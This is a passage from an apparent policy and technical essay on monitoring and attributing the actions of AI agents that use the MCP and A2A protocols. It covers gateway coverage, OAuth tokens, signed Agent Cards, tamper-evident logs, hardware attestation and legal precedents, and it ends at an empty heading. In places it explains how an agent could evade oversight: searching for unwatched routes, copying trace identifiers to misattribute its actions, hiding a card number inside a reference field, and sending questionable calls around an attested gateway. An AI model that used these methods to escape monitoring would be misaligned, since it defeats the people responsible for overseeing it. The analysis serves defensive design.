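An agent may need some effort to find an unwatched route, which is the best argument for partial coverage against an adversary. If firm B's agent has ten possible ways out, one of them unwatched, and tries them in random order, it will try an average of 4.5 watched routes before it finds the unwatched one. Each failed attempt leaves a record, and somebody could stop the agent if they read it soon enough. Firm B's odds are much worse if the agent can look up the network settings, or if it belongs to a group that shares what it learns, so that one agent's success is enough for all of them.

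A hostile operator doesn't have to search for a way around the protocols, because he controls the routes on his own machines. The useful number is the share of agent activity that crosses the protocols at the bank, the cloud company and the other firms he deals with.

### A measurement that would settle it

Measuring coverage takes a count of agent actions that doesn't come from the protocols. Firm B could get one from the services its agents act on. It would first give each agent its own account at every service, so that the records separate agents from staff. For a month it would then collect everything those accounts did and match each action to an entry at a gateway with the power to refuse it. The result might look like this, again with invented numbers:

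| Type of action | Recorded by the service | Matched at the gateway | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock query | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Customer record read | 4,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| Payment | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Taken together, the gateway saw about 42% of these actions, a number that is almost useless to the person responsible for payments.

The count would still miss some agent activity. An agent that uses a developer's password looks like the developer, and changes to files on a laptop may leave no record at any service. Monitoring each device, as Sourcegraph's customer does, would find some of this activity.

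Firm B would need a separate test for adversaries. It could plant a fake customer list and ask a security team to use its own agent to send the list to an outside address that firm B controls, without leaving an entry in the gateway's log. The test would show whether the team succeeded, which routes worked, and how many refused attempts firm B noticed.

The companies that run the models are probably best placed to count agent activity across a whole society. An application can use a tool only after the model outputs a request for it, so OpenAI or Anthropic could sort a sample of these requests into MCP calls, shell commands, built-in tools and code. If they published the figures every quarter, separately for chat applications and coding agents, the figures would replace most of the guesswork about the first share in the model. They would be least reliable for code, because the company sees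 the program but not always the 500 requests it then makes. They would also omit agents that run on openly available models on their owners' machines, a setup that a hostile operator has good reason to choose.

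## Whether the records name the right party and can be trusted

Even a complete log of every action at a gateway would be of limited use to an investigator if it named the wrong party or if someone had altered it afterwards. MCP and A2A establish identity separately for each connection, so naming the right party becomes difficult when a job passes through several firms.

Suppose a warehouse company, firm C, stores firm B's bolts and runs the MCP server for the stock database. Firm C finds that a call from firm B has reserved 400,000 bolts, ten times as many as firm A wanted, and other customers can't buy any. A buyer at firm A might have typed an extra zero. Firm A's or firm B's agent might have made a mistake or followed hidden instructions, or someone might have used a stolen token.

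### What an access token establishes

MCP's authorisation framework builds on OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use an account on another without the password. When firm B first connects its sales agent to the warehouse, firm C's server refuses the request and points to its authorisation server, the service that issues its tokens. A sales manager at firm B signs in there through a browser and approves the connection. The resulting token might contain this:

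```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm-c.example",
  "aud": "https://stock.firm-c.example/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://firm-b.example/sales-agent.json",
  "sub": "sales-manager-218",
  "scope": "stock:read stock:reserve",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The token's fields identify the issuer, the server the token is for, the client, the person who consented, the permitted actions (called scopes) and the expiry time. If firm C checks all of them, it knows that its own authorisation server gave this client these permissions with the manager's approval. This is much stronger evidence than the self-reported name in a request's `clientInfo`. But the Model Context Protocol lists logging as an intended use of `clientInfo`, so a log may well contain an unverified name next to a verified one, and an auditor has to know which one was verified.

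The records are only as reliable as the token checks behind them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name the server a token is for when they request it, and requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both steps. If firm C skips its check, a dishonest server that received a token from the sales agent could reuse it at the warehouse, provided both servers trust the same issuer. Firm C's log would then name the manager for a call that neither she nor firm B's agent made.

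The July 2026 revision tightened a related check. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that clients must now tie each set of credentials to the authorisation server that issued it, and must check the issuer's name whenever the server's response includes one. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include their name. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the client skips the check.

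Even a perfectly checked token doesn't identify which running copy of an agent acted. In the example, the client ID is the address of a web document that describes the sales agent. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that this identifies the client but doesn't authenticate a specific running agent. If firm B runs fifty copies of its sales agent and a customer's document hijacks one of them, all fifty look the same in firm C's log.

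The token also records little about whose authority the agent had. OAuth captures consent once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that the person did not foresee. The manager approved "reserve stock" in March, and her approval covers reserving 400,000 bolts as well as 40,000. If the agent later needs a scope it lacks, the server can name the missing scope and the client can request a wider token. Dissanayaka notes that each widening leaves a separate event to audit, but OAuth does not check whether the extra permission was justified. Some agents act on their own behalf, and their tokens may not name a person.

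Finally, the token doesn't identify the intermediaries. An MCP server must not pass a token it receives on to another service, and has to obtain its own credential for the next hop. This rule stops a token from being replayed further along, but it also means that each token describes only one link of the delegation chain, which runs from a person through one or more agents to a tool.

### How an employer decides which servers its staff can reach

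Under ordinary MCP authorisation, every employee approves every server separately, and the employer may not know what they approved. Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an official extension that moves the decision to the employer's identity provider. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the flow, which for firm B's sales manager would go like this:

1. She signs in to the sales application with her company account. The application receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is, and keeps it.
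2. The application asks firm B's identity provider to exchange the ID token for a grant that it can present to firm C.
3. The identity provider checks firm B's policy, such as whether the warehouse is an approved server and whether her group may use it. If not, it returns an error and the application never gets a token for that server.
4. If the policy allows it, the application presents the grant to firm C's authorisation server. That server checks the signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry, then issues its own access token.
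5. The application uses the access token for its tool calls. Firm B's identity provider takes no part in them.

The grant is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). Firm C still controls what its tokens permit. Atlassian has a version in private beta for its own MCP server, and likewise issues its own scoped tokens after validating the employer's assertion.

When Model Context Protocol announced that the extension was stable, it listed Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and Asana, Figma and Linear among the servers. It also promised "one auditable trail across every connector". The trail covers only decisions about access, so it would omit the reservation of 400,000 bolts in step 5. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up*, from Obot, a company that sells MCP management software, describes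 the extension as determining only whether a given user can access a given server.

Revocation has a similar limit. The documentation claims that when an employer withdraws access, the change takes effect immediately across all clients. But in the flow it describes, firm C doesn't consult firm B's identity provider on each call, so the change probably doesn't invalidate a token firm C has already issued. Obot's article notes that firms can shorten token lifetimes in this flow without making staff less productive, because the application can renew tokens without another consent screen.

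An investigator should also check who signed the assertion. According to Anthropic, it may come from the customer's identity provider or from Claude. If it came from Claude, the AI vendor, not the employer, has vouched for the user.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

Firm A has the opposite problem from firm C. Before its purchasing agent sends an enquiry, the firm wants to confirm that the sales agent it found belongs to firm B. An A2A Agent Card can carry a signature for this purpose.

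To sign its card, firm B's software leaves out the `signatures` field and puts the rest into a standard form, with the keys in a fixed order and the spaces removed, so that two copies with the same content produce the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. The purchasing agent rebuilds the same form and checks the signature with firm B's public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the address in the card to send enquiries elsewhere.

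Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, warns that a mathematically valid signature isn't enough to show who issued a card. A card can include a web address for the public key, so an impostor could write a card in firm B's name, sign it with his own key and point to his own key set, and the signature would be valid. Firm A therefore needs its own list of accepted signers and a rule for withdrawn keys. Signing is also optional, and clients are only advised to verify signatures where they exist. If firm A accepts unsigned cards, the impostor can delete the signature.

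A valid card doesn't authorise anything, because it describes only the agent that receives requests. Its signature doesn't cover the enquiry that firm A later sends, or show that firm A's agent holds a genuine token or that firm B will let it use a particular skill. Firm B has to authenticate each request and apply its own rules. Under the A2A Protocol guidance, the identity it authenticates may be a person, an application or both, so two firms can follow the guidance and still differ on whether the seller receives the buyer's name.

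Gateways can also break card signatures. Version 0.10.0 of the gateway from API7.ai, Lin's employer, rewrites the addresses in a card so that traffic comes through the gateway, but keeps the old signature, which is then invalid. Lin advises customers to fetch signed cards by a route that avoids the rewriting. A firm that wants both a gateway and verified cards has to plan for this, for example by having the gateway check the original card and then sign its own version.

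*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed a stronger card whose presenter would have to prove that it holds a private key. A later draft has replaced *SD Agent*.

### Three logs of one reservation

Now the investigator collects the records. Assume that all three firms logged carefully and passed on the same trace identifier, shortened here to four characters:

```text
FIRM A
09:14:01  buyer-52 asks the purchasing agent for 40,000 M8 bolts
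09:14:02  A2A enquiry to firm B, which opens task-7731        trace 5c1f

FIRM B
09:14:02  A2A enquiry from client firm-a-purchasing,
          task-7731                                           trace 5c1f
09:14:03  MCP call to firm C: query_stock                     trace 5c1f
09:14:05  MCP call to firm C: reserve_stock                   trace 5c1f

FIRM C
09:14:03  query_stock, 40,000
          client sales-agent.json, user sales-manager-218     trace 5c1f
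09:14:05  reserve_stock, 400,000
          client sales-agent.json, user sales-manager-218     trace 5c1f
```

Firm C's log alone points to the sales manager, who may have been on holiday. Firm A's log shows that the buyer asked for the right quantity, and the stock query also had it right, so the extra zero most likely appeared inside firm B between 09:14:03 and 09:14:05. The investigator needed more than one log to work this out. To find out which copy of the sales agent made the mistake, and whether a hidden instruction caused it, she needs the conversation stored in firm B's application.

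The delegation chain has a gap at almost every handover:

| Handover | What connects the two sides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer to purchasing agent | Firm A's sign-in records and prompts | Firm B may never learn the buyer's identity |
| Purchasing agent to sales agent | Task ID and firm A's token | Proof that the buyer approved this enquiry |
| Sales agent to stock server | The trace identifier, if firm B passed it on | Proof that the enquiry gave a reason to reserve anything |
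| Stock server to its database | The server's own account | Which client or person caused the change |

The worst gap is in the third row. Firm A's token is not passed beyond firm B, and the sales agent then uses a different token, issued months earlier for a different person. Only firm B's software connects the two tokens.

A trace identifier lets the investigator match a call directly to task-7731. Without one, she would have to match entries by time, and if firm B's agents handle ten enquiries a second, any of ten enquiries could have caused a call logged to the nearest second. But the identifier is only a label that any program can copy or drop. A hijacked sales agent could attach firm A's identifier to a reservation that had nothing to do with firm A, and all three logs would then wrongly link the reservation to firm A.

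Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose their own registry to fill this gap, so they have reason to emphasise it. But the stock reservation example supports their point, since a court would learn little about fault from seeing that the sales manager's token allowed `stock:reserve`.

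### Planned repairs to agent identity

The August 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol includes work on agent identity. This work covers agents that run in the cloud with their own identity, act for an absent user, or delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. The plan combines several existing mechanisms that address different gaps.

Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it, whether or not they are the legitimate client, according to a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), a body that sets internet standards. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a way to tie the token to the client. The client creates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server binds the token to the public key. The client signs a new proof for each request with the private key, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it.

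If firm C had required DPoP, the investigator could almost rule out a copied token, but not a hijacked agent, which would still hold its own key. Ping Identity's *Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) in the AuthPlayground* stresses that DPoP doesn't give a running program an identity or require a person or a delegation. Workload identity federation supplies the program's identity. The platform that runs the sales agent issues it a short-lived credential, and firm C's authorisation server accepts credentials from that platform. Firm B could then give each of the agent's fifty copies a separate name, so that a log could show which one acted.

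Token exchange is the mechanism most relevant to the delegation chain. An agent hands in one token and receives another for the next hop. OAuth's standard for this, RFC 8693, lets the new token name both the person and the parties acting for them:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm-c.example",
  "aud": "https://stock.firm-c.example/mcp",
  "sub": "buyer-52@firm-a.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sales-agent-17@firm-b.example",
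    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-3@firm-a.example" }
  },
  "scope": "stock:read"
}
```

Here `act` identifies the current actor, and the nested `act` identifies the one before it. With such a token, firm C could see that copy 17 of the sales agent was working on an enquiry from firm A's buyer. The token's narrower scope would also have blocked the reservation. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so firm C may log the purchasing agent but shouldn't base access decisions on it.

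This would be hard to arrange between firms that barely know each other. Firm C would have to trust the information that firm A's identity provider supplies about its buyer, and firm B would reveal its customers to its warehouse. A code that only firm A could match to the buyer would hide her name, but the warehouse would still learn which company was buying bolts.

### Logs that show when someone has changed them

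Better identity doesn't help if firm B edits its log before the investigator arrives. A hash chain makes editing detectable by giving each log entry a hash that also covers the hash before it:

```text
h1 = hash(start, entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1,    entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2,    entry 3)
```

If firm B changes 400,000 to 40,000 in entry 2, `h2` no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. Firm B can avoid this by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards, which takes very little time. It can also delete entries from the end of the log, since the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

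Keeping the latest hash where firm B can't change it solves both problems. If firm B sends the hash to firm A every minute, firm B can rewrite undetected only the entries made since the last hash it sent. But the chain still can't reveal an entry that firm B never wrote, because it protects only the entries added to it.

### Attested records with cMCP

The open-source project cMCP (Confidential MCP) tries to take the log out of the operator's control. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), published in July on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, describes it as a gateway that runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted in memory and shields them from the operating system and the machine's operator.

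The processor takes a fingerprint of the software in that area and signs an attestation that others can check against the chip maker's published keys. cMCP adds a fingerprint of the policy to the attestation before any call runs. If firm B used cMCP, an outsider could confirm that the rules in force were the ones firm B had agreed to, and that nobody had swapped in looser ones later.

The sales agent then sends each tool call to cMCP instead of to the warehouse. cMCP applies its policy to allow the call, block it or redact part of it, and adds the call to an audit chain sealed by the hardware. A signed record leaves the protected area, showing which tools the agent called, how cMCP applied the policy to each call and which set of policies it had loaded. Anyone with the record can verify it offline. By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session, but a firm can configure it to produce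 one per call.

For the 400,000 bolts, the record would be good evidence that firm B's agent called `reserve_stock` and that the agreed policy allowed it. Siddique's description of the contents doesn't mention arguments, so the investigator might still need firm C's log for the quantity. He also acknowledges what attestation can't prove. A policy with no limit on reservations would pass every check. The attestation stops at the gateway, so it doesn't cover what firm C's server did with the call, though he plans to extend it to the server.

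An attested gateway can also be bypassed, like any other gateway. Firm B could send its harmless calls through cMCP and its questionable ones through a separate script, then show the investigator a flawless record of the harmless ones. Firm C could prevent this by refusing reservations that don't arrive through an attested gateway.

The hardware can fail too. Siddique acknowledges TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched systems protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. They used a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between the processor and its DDR5 memory. With such a key, an attacker could sign a convincing attestation for software that never ran in a protected area. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Siddique states that cMCP's design assumes a remote attacker or a rogue administrator, not someone with that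 access.

This assumption fits some of the earlier cases much better than others. If firm B is honest but its agent is disobedient, attestation helps because the agent can't attach a device to the memory. It also helps if an administrator at firm B is working from home and wants to hide a mistake. But a hostile owner who keeps the server in his own office has everything the attack requires. In that case, an investigator should want the gateway to run on a machine held by someone else, such as a cloud company, though she then has to trust that company and the chip maker.

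cMCP is also young. It is a developer preview, and Siddique reports that its verifiers for AMD and Intel hardware have checked genuine evidence from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, while the one for TPMs, a type of security chip, hasn't had the same test. It can run in a software mode without special hardware. A record from that mode has no chip behind it, so anyone who accepts it is trusting firm B again. The project is working on anchoring records in a transparency log, a public list that others can inspect, which would make it harder for firm B to show different records to different people.

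### A true record of messages with a hidden purpose

Even if every message is logged, every party has a verified name and nobody has altered the records, an investigator could still misread them, because A2A doesn't require agents to disclose their reasoning. For example, a firm's purchasing agent would send twenty sellers the same enquiries about their stock of M8 bolts whether it was looking for a good price or checking how much its competitors could buy, so that the firm could buy it all first and leave them short.

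Agents can also hide information in messages that look normal. For example, a hijacked sales agent could encode a 16-digit payment card number in a quotation's reference number. Twelve characters drawn from letters and digits allow about 4.7 billion billion combinations, which is more than enough. The signed record would contain the reference exactly as the agent sent it, but a policy that looks for card numbers would not detect the hidden one.

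To learn a message's purpose, an investigator needs to see what led up to it, and most of that is in the AI application. In the Hugging Face case, METR could say something about the agents' motives because it examined their reasoning as well as their behaviour. A duty to log A2A and MCP messages wouldn't have given it that reasoning. Firm A has no technical means of getting the same information from firm B, and firm B has good reasons to refuse, since its sales agent's reasoning may include the lowest price it will accept.

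The twenty enquiries look more suspicious if firm A then reserves all the stock it found. But each seller holds only its own records, so none can see the pattern alone.

### Testing whether an outsider can reconstruct an incident

Lin proposes that a deployment succeeds if the same caller, card, tenant and policy decision "can be reconstructed" when something goes wrong. This is a better standard than whether logs exist, and firms could test it by staging incidents. Neither Lin nor Siddique reports such a test.

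One team would set up about thirty incidents across firms A, B and C, including a buyer's typing error, a hijacked agent, a stolen token, a dropped trace identifier, a copied trace identifier and a log with entries removed. The team would use separate equipment to record what happened. Outside investigators would receive only the records the firms normally keep, with no help from the firms' staff. For each incident, they would state who made the original request, which copy of which agent acted, what permission it had, what changed as a result, and whether any records were missing or altered, with "cannot tell" as an acceptable answer.

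The scoring should treat a wrong name as much worse than "cannot tell", because a firm might dismiss or sue the wrong person. The copied trace identifier is the most revealing case, because investigators who trust it will confidently blame firm A. Thirty incidents would be a small sample, so even if the investigators never named a wrong party, the true rate of wrong names could be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

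The team could repeat the exercise with different investigators and fewer aids, first without trace identifiers, then without exchanged tokens or attested records. The drop in score each time would show how much the missing aid contributes, which would help a firm decide what to pay for.

At least one incident should have firm B refuse to hand over anything. Investigators could still find from the other two logs that firm A asked for 40,000 bolts and that firm B's token reserved 400,000. But firm A might have altered its own log, so before blaming firm B, investigators would need either firm B's signed receipt for the enquiry or an entry hash that firm A had given to someone else before the dispute began.

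## Why firms would adopt the checks, and what law could require

Firm B would have to pay for that signed receipt or shared hash, which might mainly help firm A in a dispute. Many of the checks have this problem. Firms have strong reasons to connect their agents through MCP and A2A, but weaker and more uneven reasons to log and restrict what the agents do there.

### The protocol pays for itself without any checks

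If ten AI applications each need to reach twenty tools, developers might have to write 200 connectors without a common standard, but only ten clients and twenty servers with MCP. This saves them work as soon as the connections work, whether or not anybody keeps a log. Each new server also makes every existing client more useful, which attracts more developers.

Checks don't spread this way. If firm C's warehouse accepts only callers with a verified identity and a rival warehouse accepts anyone, a developer in a hurry will connect to the rival.

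*Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that early agent deployments put features and immediate value ahead of security because companies are under pressure to show a return on their AI spending. Giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and many people hand over their own passwords. The post's conclusion that, for consumers, the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path" is another argument for logging by default.

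### Who gains from the checks and who pays

| Party | What it gains | What it pays or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Sales to cautious companies, and evidence for fixing faults | Extra engineering, and a record of its product's mistakes |
| Tool owner | Proof of who made a request, and fewer false orders | Lost business from clients that can't identify themselves |
| Employer | Fewer costly errors, and an easier audit | Fees, staff time, delay and a store of sensitive data |
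| Customer | Evidence in a dispute | Its own data in somebody else's log |
| Insurer | A better estimate of risk, and evidence about claims | Inspection costs, and customers lost to laxer insurers |

The firm that employs an agent has the strongest private reason to pay for the checks, because it bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake such as ordering ten times too many bolts. Large customers and auditors also press firms to adopt the checks. Zuplo, which sells gateways, expects that by the end of 2026 companies' security reviews will require narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, a way to stop an agent immediately, and a log from which someone can reconstruct its actions. Zuplo argues that a written policy won't satisfy an auditor, who will ask where the firm enforces it.

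Few firms seem to be ready for such a review. Zuplo cites figures from Kiteworks, a security company, in which 63% of organisations couldn't hold agents to their intended purpose, 60% couldn't quickly stop a misbehaving agent, and 55% couldn't isolate AI systems from the wider network. Zuplo cautions that these are a vendor's numbers. If they are even roughly right, private demand has so far been too weak to get the checks installed at most firms.

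Insurers could get firms to adopt these checks faster than auditors could. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, and firms that had ignored advice to install it for years did so to keep their cover. Insurers could likewise make a gateway a condition of cover. They would first want claims data showing that firms with gateways lose less money, and agents are probably too new to have produced much.

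### What a log costs, and what it can cost later

Storage is the smallest part of the cost. An audit record like the sample for the stock query takes up about 0.7 KB. If firm B's agents make a million calls a day, six months of records take up about 128 GB, which costs a few dollars a month to store in the cloud. If firm B also keeps 200 KB of conversation with each call, the total is nearly 37,000 GB. Storing that costs about $730 a month at $0.02 per GB, though services that make logs searchable charge far more.

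The larger expense is paying people to read the records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other agencies, warns that agents' logs are long, often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard for reviewers to find anything useful. If nobody at firm B reads the log, it won't stop anything, though it may still help an investigator.

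A log also creates risks for the firm that keeps it. Prompts and tool results contain prices, customers' names and sometimes passwords, so a thief who breaks into the log gets material that firm B otherwise keeps in separate systems. Firm B may also have to search the log when a customer asks for a copy of her personal data.

The risk of lawsuits may also discourage firms from logging. Suppose the log shows that the sales agent got quantities wrong fourteen times before it reserved 400,000 bolts. Firm C's lawyers could use those entries to argue that firm B knew about the fault. Courts can punish a firm for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to create that evidence. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered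 OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. A lawyer who has read about that case might well advise firm B to log as little as possible.

### The benefit that firm B doesn't collect

The usual reason to monitor an agent is to guard against ordinary losses, such as wrong orders and leaked customer lists. Containment guards against rare disasters whose victims would mostly have no connection to the firm. Economists would call protecting those victims an external benefit, because firm B pays for the protection and other people receive it.

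Suppose an agent at a firm like firm B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe costing €100 billion. The expected harm is €100,000 a year. If blocking the agent's other routes reduces the risk by a fifth, the public gains €20,000 a year. But firm B is worth only €20 million and can't lose more than that, so its own gain from the lower risk of catastrophe is about €4 a year.

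Here is how firm B's choices might look, with invented yearly figures:

| Check | Cost | Ordinary losses firm B avoids | Catastrophic harm the public avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic log at a gateway | €20,000 | €45,000 | €2,000 |
| Blocking every other route | €40,000 | €25,000 | €20,000 |
| Copy of the log with an outside party | €10,000 | €2,000 | €3,000 |

Firm B will buy the basic log without a law, since it saves the firm more than it costs. Blocking the other routes would cost the firm €15,000 more than it saves, so the firm won't do it voluntarily, even though the combined benefit of €45,000 to the firm and the public justifies the cost. The outside copy isn't worth its cost even counting the public's benefit, so a sensible law wouldn't require it of a firm like this.

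The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance were one in ten million, the public benefit of blocking other routes would fall to €2,000, and a law requiring it of every such firm would waste money. If the chance were one in a hundred thousand, even the outside copy would be well worth its cost. People who disagree about mandatory checks may therefore disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or about whether a bolt seller's agent could ever contribute to one. A law could avoid some of this argument by covering only agents with dangerous access, such as those that can move large sums or order hazardous biological materials.

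The model also assumes that firm B wants to prevent harm. The checks would leave the hostile owner worse off even if they were free, so a subsidy or a cheaper gateway won't persuade him to adopt them.

### What authorities ask for now

American, allied and European authorities have all published something on records of what AI systems do. Only the European rules are binding law:

| Document | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Does it name a protocol? |
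|---|---|---|---|
| US project on agent identity and authorization | No | Enterprises that run agents | MCP, but not A2A |
| Guidance from six cyber agencies | No | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Neither |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Neither |

The US project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples of security technology. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed that the centre show how existing identity standards apply to agents. They listed six standards to consider, including MCP and OAuth, and asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", which goes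 beyond what an MCP message now contains.

The project would cover agents inside an enterprise, where the operator has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. It might therefore help firm B with its careless developer or disobedient agent, but it would give firm A little help against a hostile seller. The project is also at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's newer term for AI), the centre has published a summary of the comments, is still accepting more, and has yet to release a draft project description. It plans to produce a voluntary practice guide.

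The six agencies' guidance is much more detailed. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends:

- a unified audit log of all interactions between agents;
- human-readable records of tool use;
- a cryptographic identity for each agent;
- a central service that checks identity and permission on every request;
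- no write access to the logs for agents, and human approval for any request to delete them.

These recommendations would cover most of what advocates of mandatory checks want inside a firm. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, which would rule out many uses that companies are already paying for. The guidance may still gain some force if auditors and courts treat it as the ordinary standard of care.

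The NSA followed in the same month with advice specifically on MCP. It recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It also warns that MCP-aware security proxies are still maturing, so a law requiring one today would force firms to buy products that the NSA says to use with caution.

### The EU's logging duty

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help with spotting risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets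 the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

The Act allows fines for breaching this duty of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duty. According to National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The date for AI that is part of a regulated product is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

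Firm B's sales agent probably falls outside all of this, because selling bolts isn't a high-risk use. If firm B had an agent that ranked job applicants, the duty would apply. Someone who runs an agent for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act.

The Act's logging duty applies to the AI system, so a firm can't escape it by moving from MCP to a script, as it could with a rule written into MCP. But the Act doesn't specify which data to record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes, except that Article 12 sets minimum contents for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result. Two firms could therefore both comply while keeping logs that an investigator couldn't match to each other. A technical standard could specify what logs must contain, and a common audit record in MCP and A2A would suit that purpose.

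For eight months, stand-alone systems will have to keep logs but product-based ones won't yet. Researchers could use this gap to measure the duty's effect. They could stage the same incidents in both groups before December 2027 and again in early 2028, and see whether investigators got better at reconstructing them only in the stand-alone group. The comparison would be rough, since medical devices and hiring tools differ in many other ways.

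### Wiretap capability: CALEA

Telephone networks offer two precedents. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 required US telephone carriers to build their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police when a court ordered a wiretap. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US carriers, extended the requirement to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

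Congress required a capability but left the design to industry, so police agencies can't dictate the design of equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant under the Act. An order would expose a carrier that lacked the capability, and a court could then fine it up to $10,000 a day. Congress also authorised $500 million to pay for changes to older equipment.

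A law on agents could similarly require certain firms to be able to reconstruct what their agents did, and accept an audit extension to MCP as one way to comply. Vendors would then have a reason to write the extension. MCP's March 2026 roadmap invited affected companies to help define this kind of work. CALEA is narrower in one respect, because it requires carriers to be able to wiretap a named target but doesn't make them record everyone's calls.

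CALEA exempts "information services", which left email and most messaging apps outside it, and a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. People who wanted privacy, including criminals, could legally switch to an encrypted app. Implementation was also slow. The deadline slipped from October 1998 to June 2000, and in 2006 the Justice Department's inspector general reported FBI estimates that carriers had activated the required software on most newer wireless switches but only a small minority of landline ones. These figures measure the capability to intercept calls, not how many crimes the police solved because of the law.

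The capability also attracted spies. In 2024, hackers linked to China broke into several US carriers, and US agencies confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A compulsory log of agents' actions would be at least as attractive to spies, because it would hold many firms' business secrets in readable form.

### Signed telephone calls: STIR/SHAKEN

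The second precedent, STIR/SHAKEN, is closer to agent identity. It is a set of standards for signing telephone calls, designed to stop callers from displaying a false number. The TRACED Act of 2019 required the FCC to mandate the standards. Large voice providers had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021, and smaller providers had later deadlines.

When a customer makes a call, the provider signs a token much like this one and sends it along with the call:

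```json
{
  "attest": "A",
  "orig": { "tn": "12025550123" },
  "dest": { "tn": ["12125550198"] },
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "origid": "8f3c1e52-6a0b-4d1e-9c77-2b5f0a91d6e4"
}
```

The receiving provider checks the signature. An "A" means the first provider knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A "B" means it knows only the customer, and a "C" means it knows only where the call entered its network.

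Compliance is easy to check from outside, because the next provider can see whether a call has a valid signature. Providers must also register in an FCC database and describe how they fight illegal calls. Since September 2021, other providers have had to refuse calls that come directly from an unregistered provider. In August 2025, the FCC cut off more than 1,200 providers by removing them from the database, a penalty that MCP and A2A lack.

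Signatures disappear when a call crosses older equipment that can't carry them. TransNexus, which sells software against unwanted calls, found in 2024 that only around 40% of calls still had a signature on arrival. A valid signature can also support a false claim. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and displayed a local party official's number. The provider Lingo Telecom had given the calls an "A" without properly checking whether the customer had the right to use the number, and it later paid $1 million to settle the case. An `onBehalfOf` field in an agent's request could likewise be false even with a valid signature.

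The results are mixed. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, including legal ones such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period. How much of that fall came from signatures is unclear, because regulators were also pursuing the worst callers directly. In July 2022, the FCC ordered providers to stop carrying the traffic of one large operation that sold fake car warranties, and it later reported a 99% drop in those calls. This suggests that identity helps most when somebody uses it to refuse a known offender.

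### Where the comparison with telephones fails

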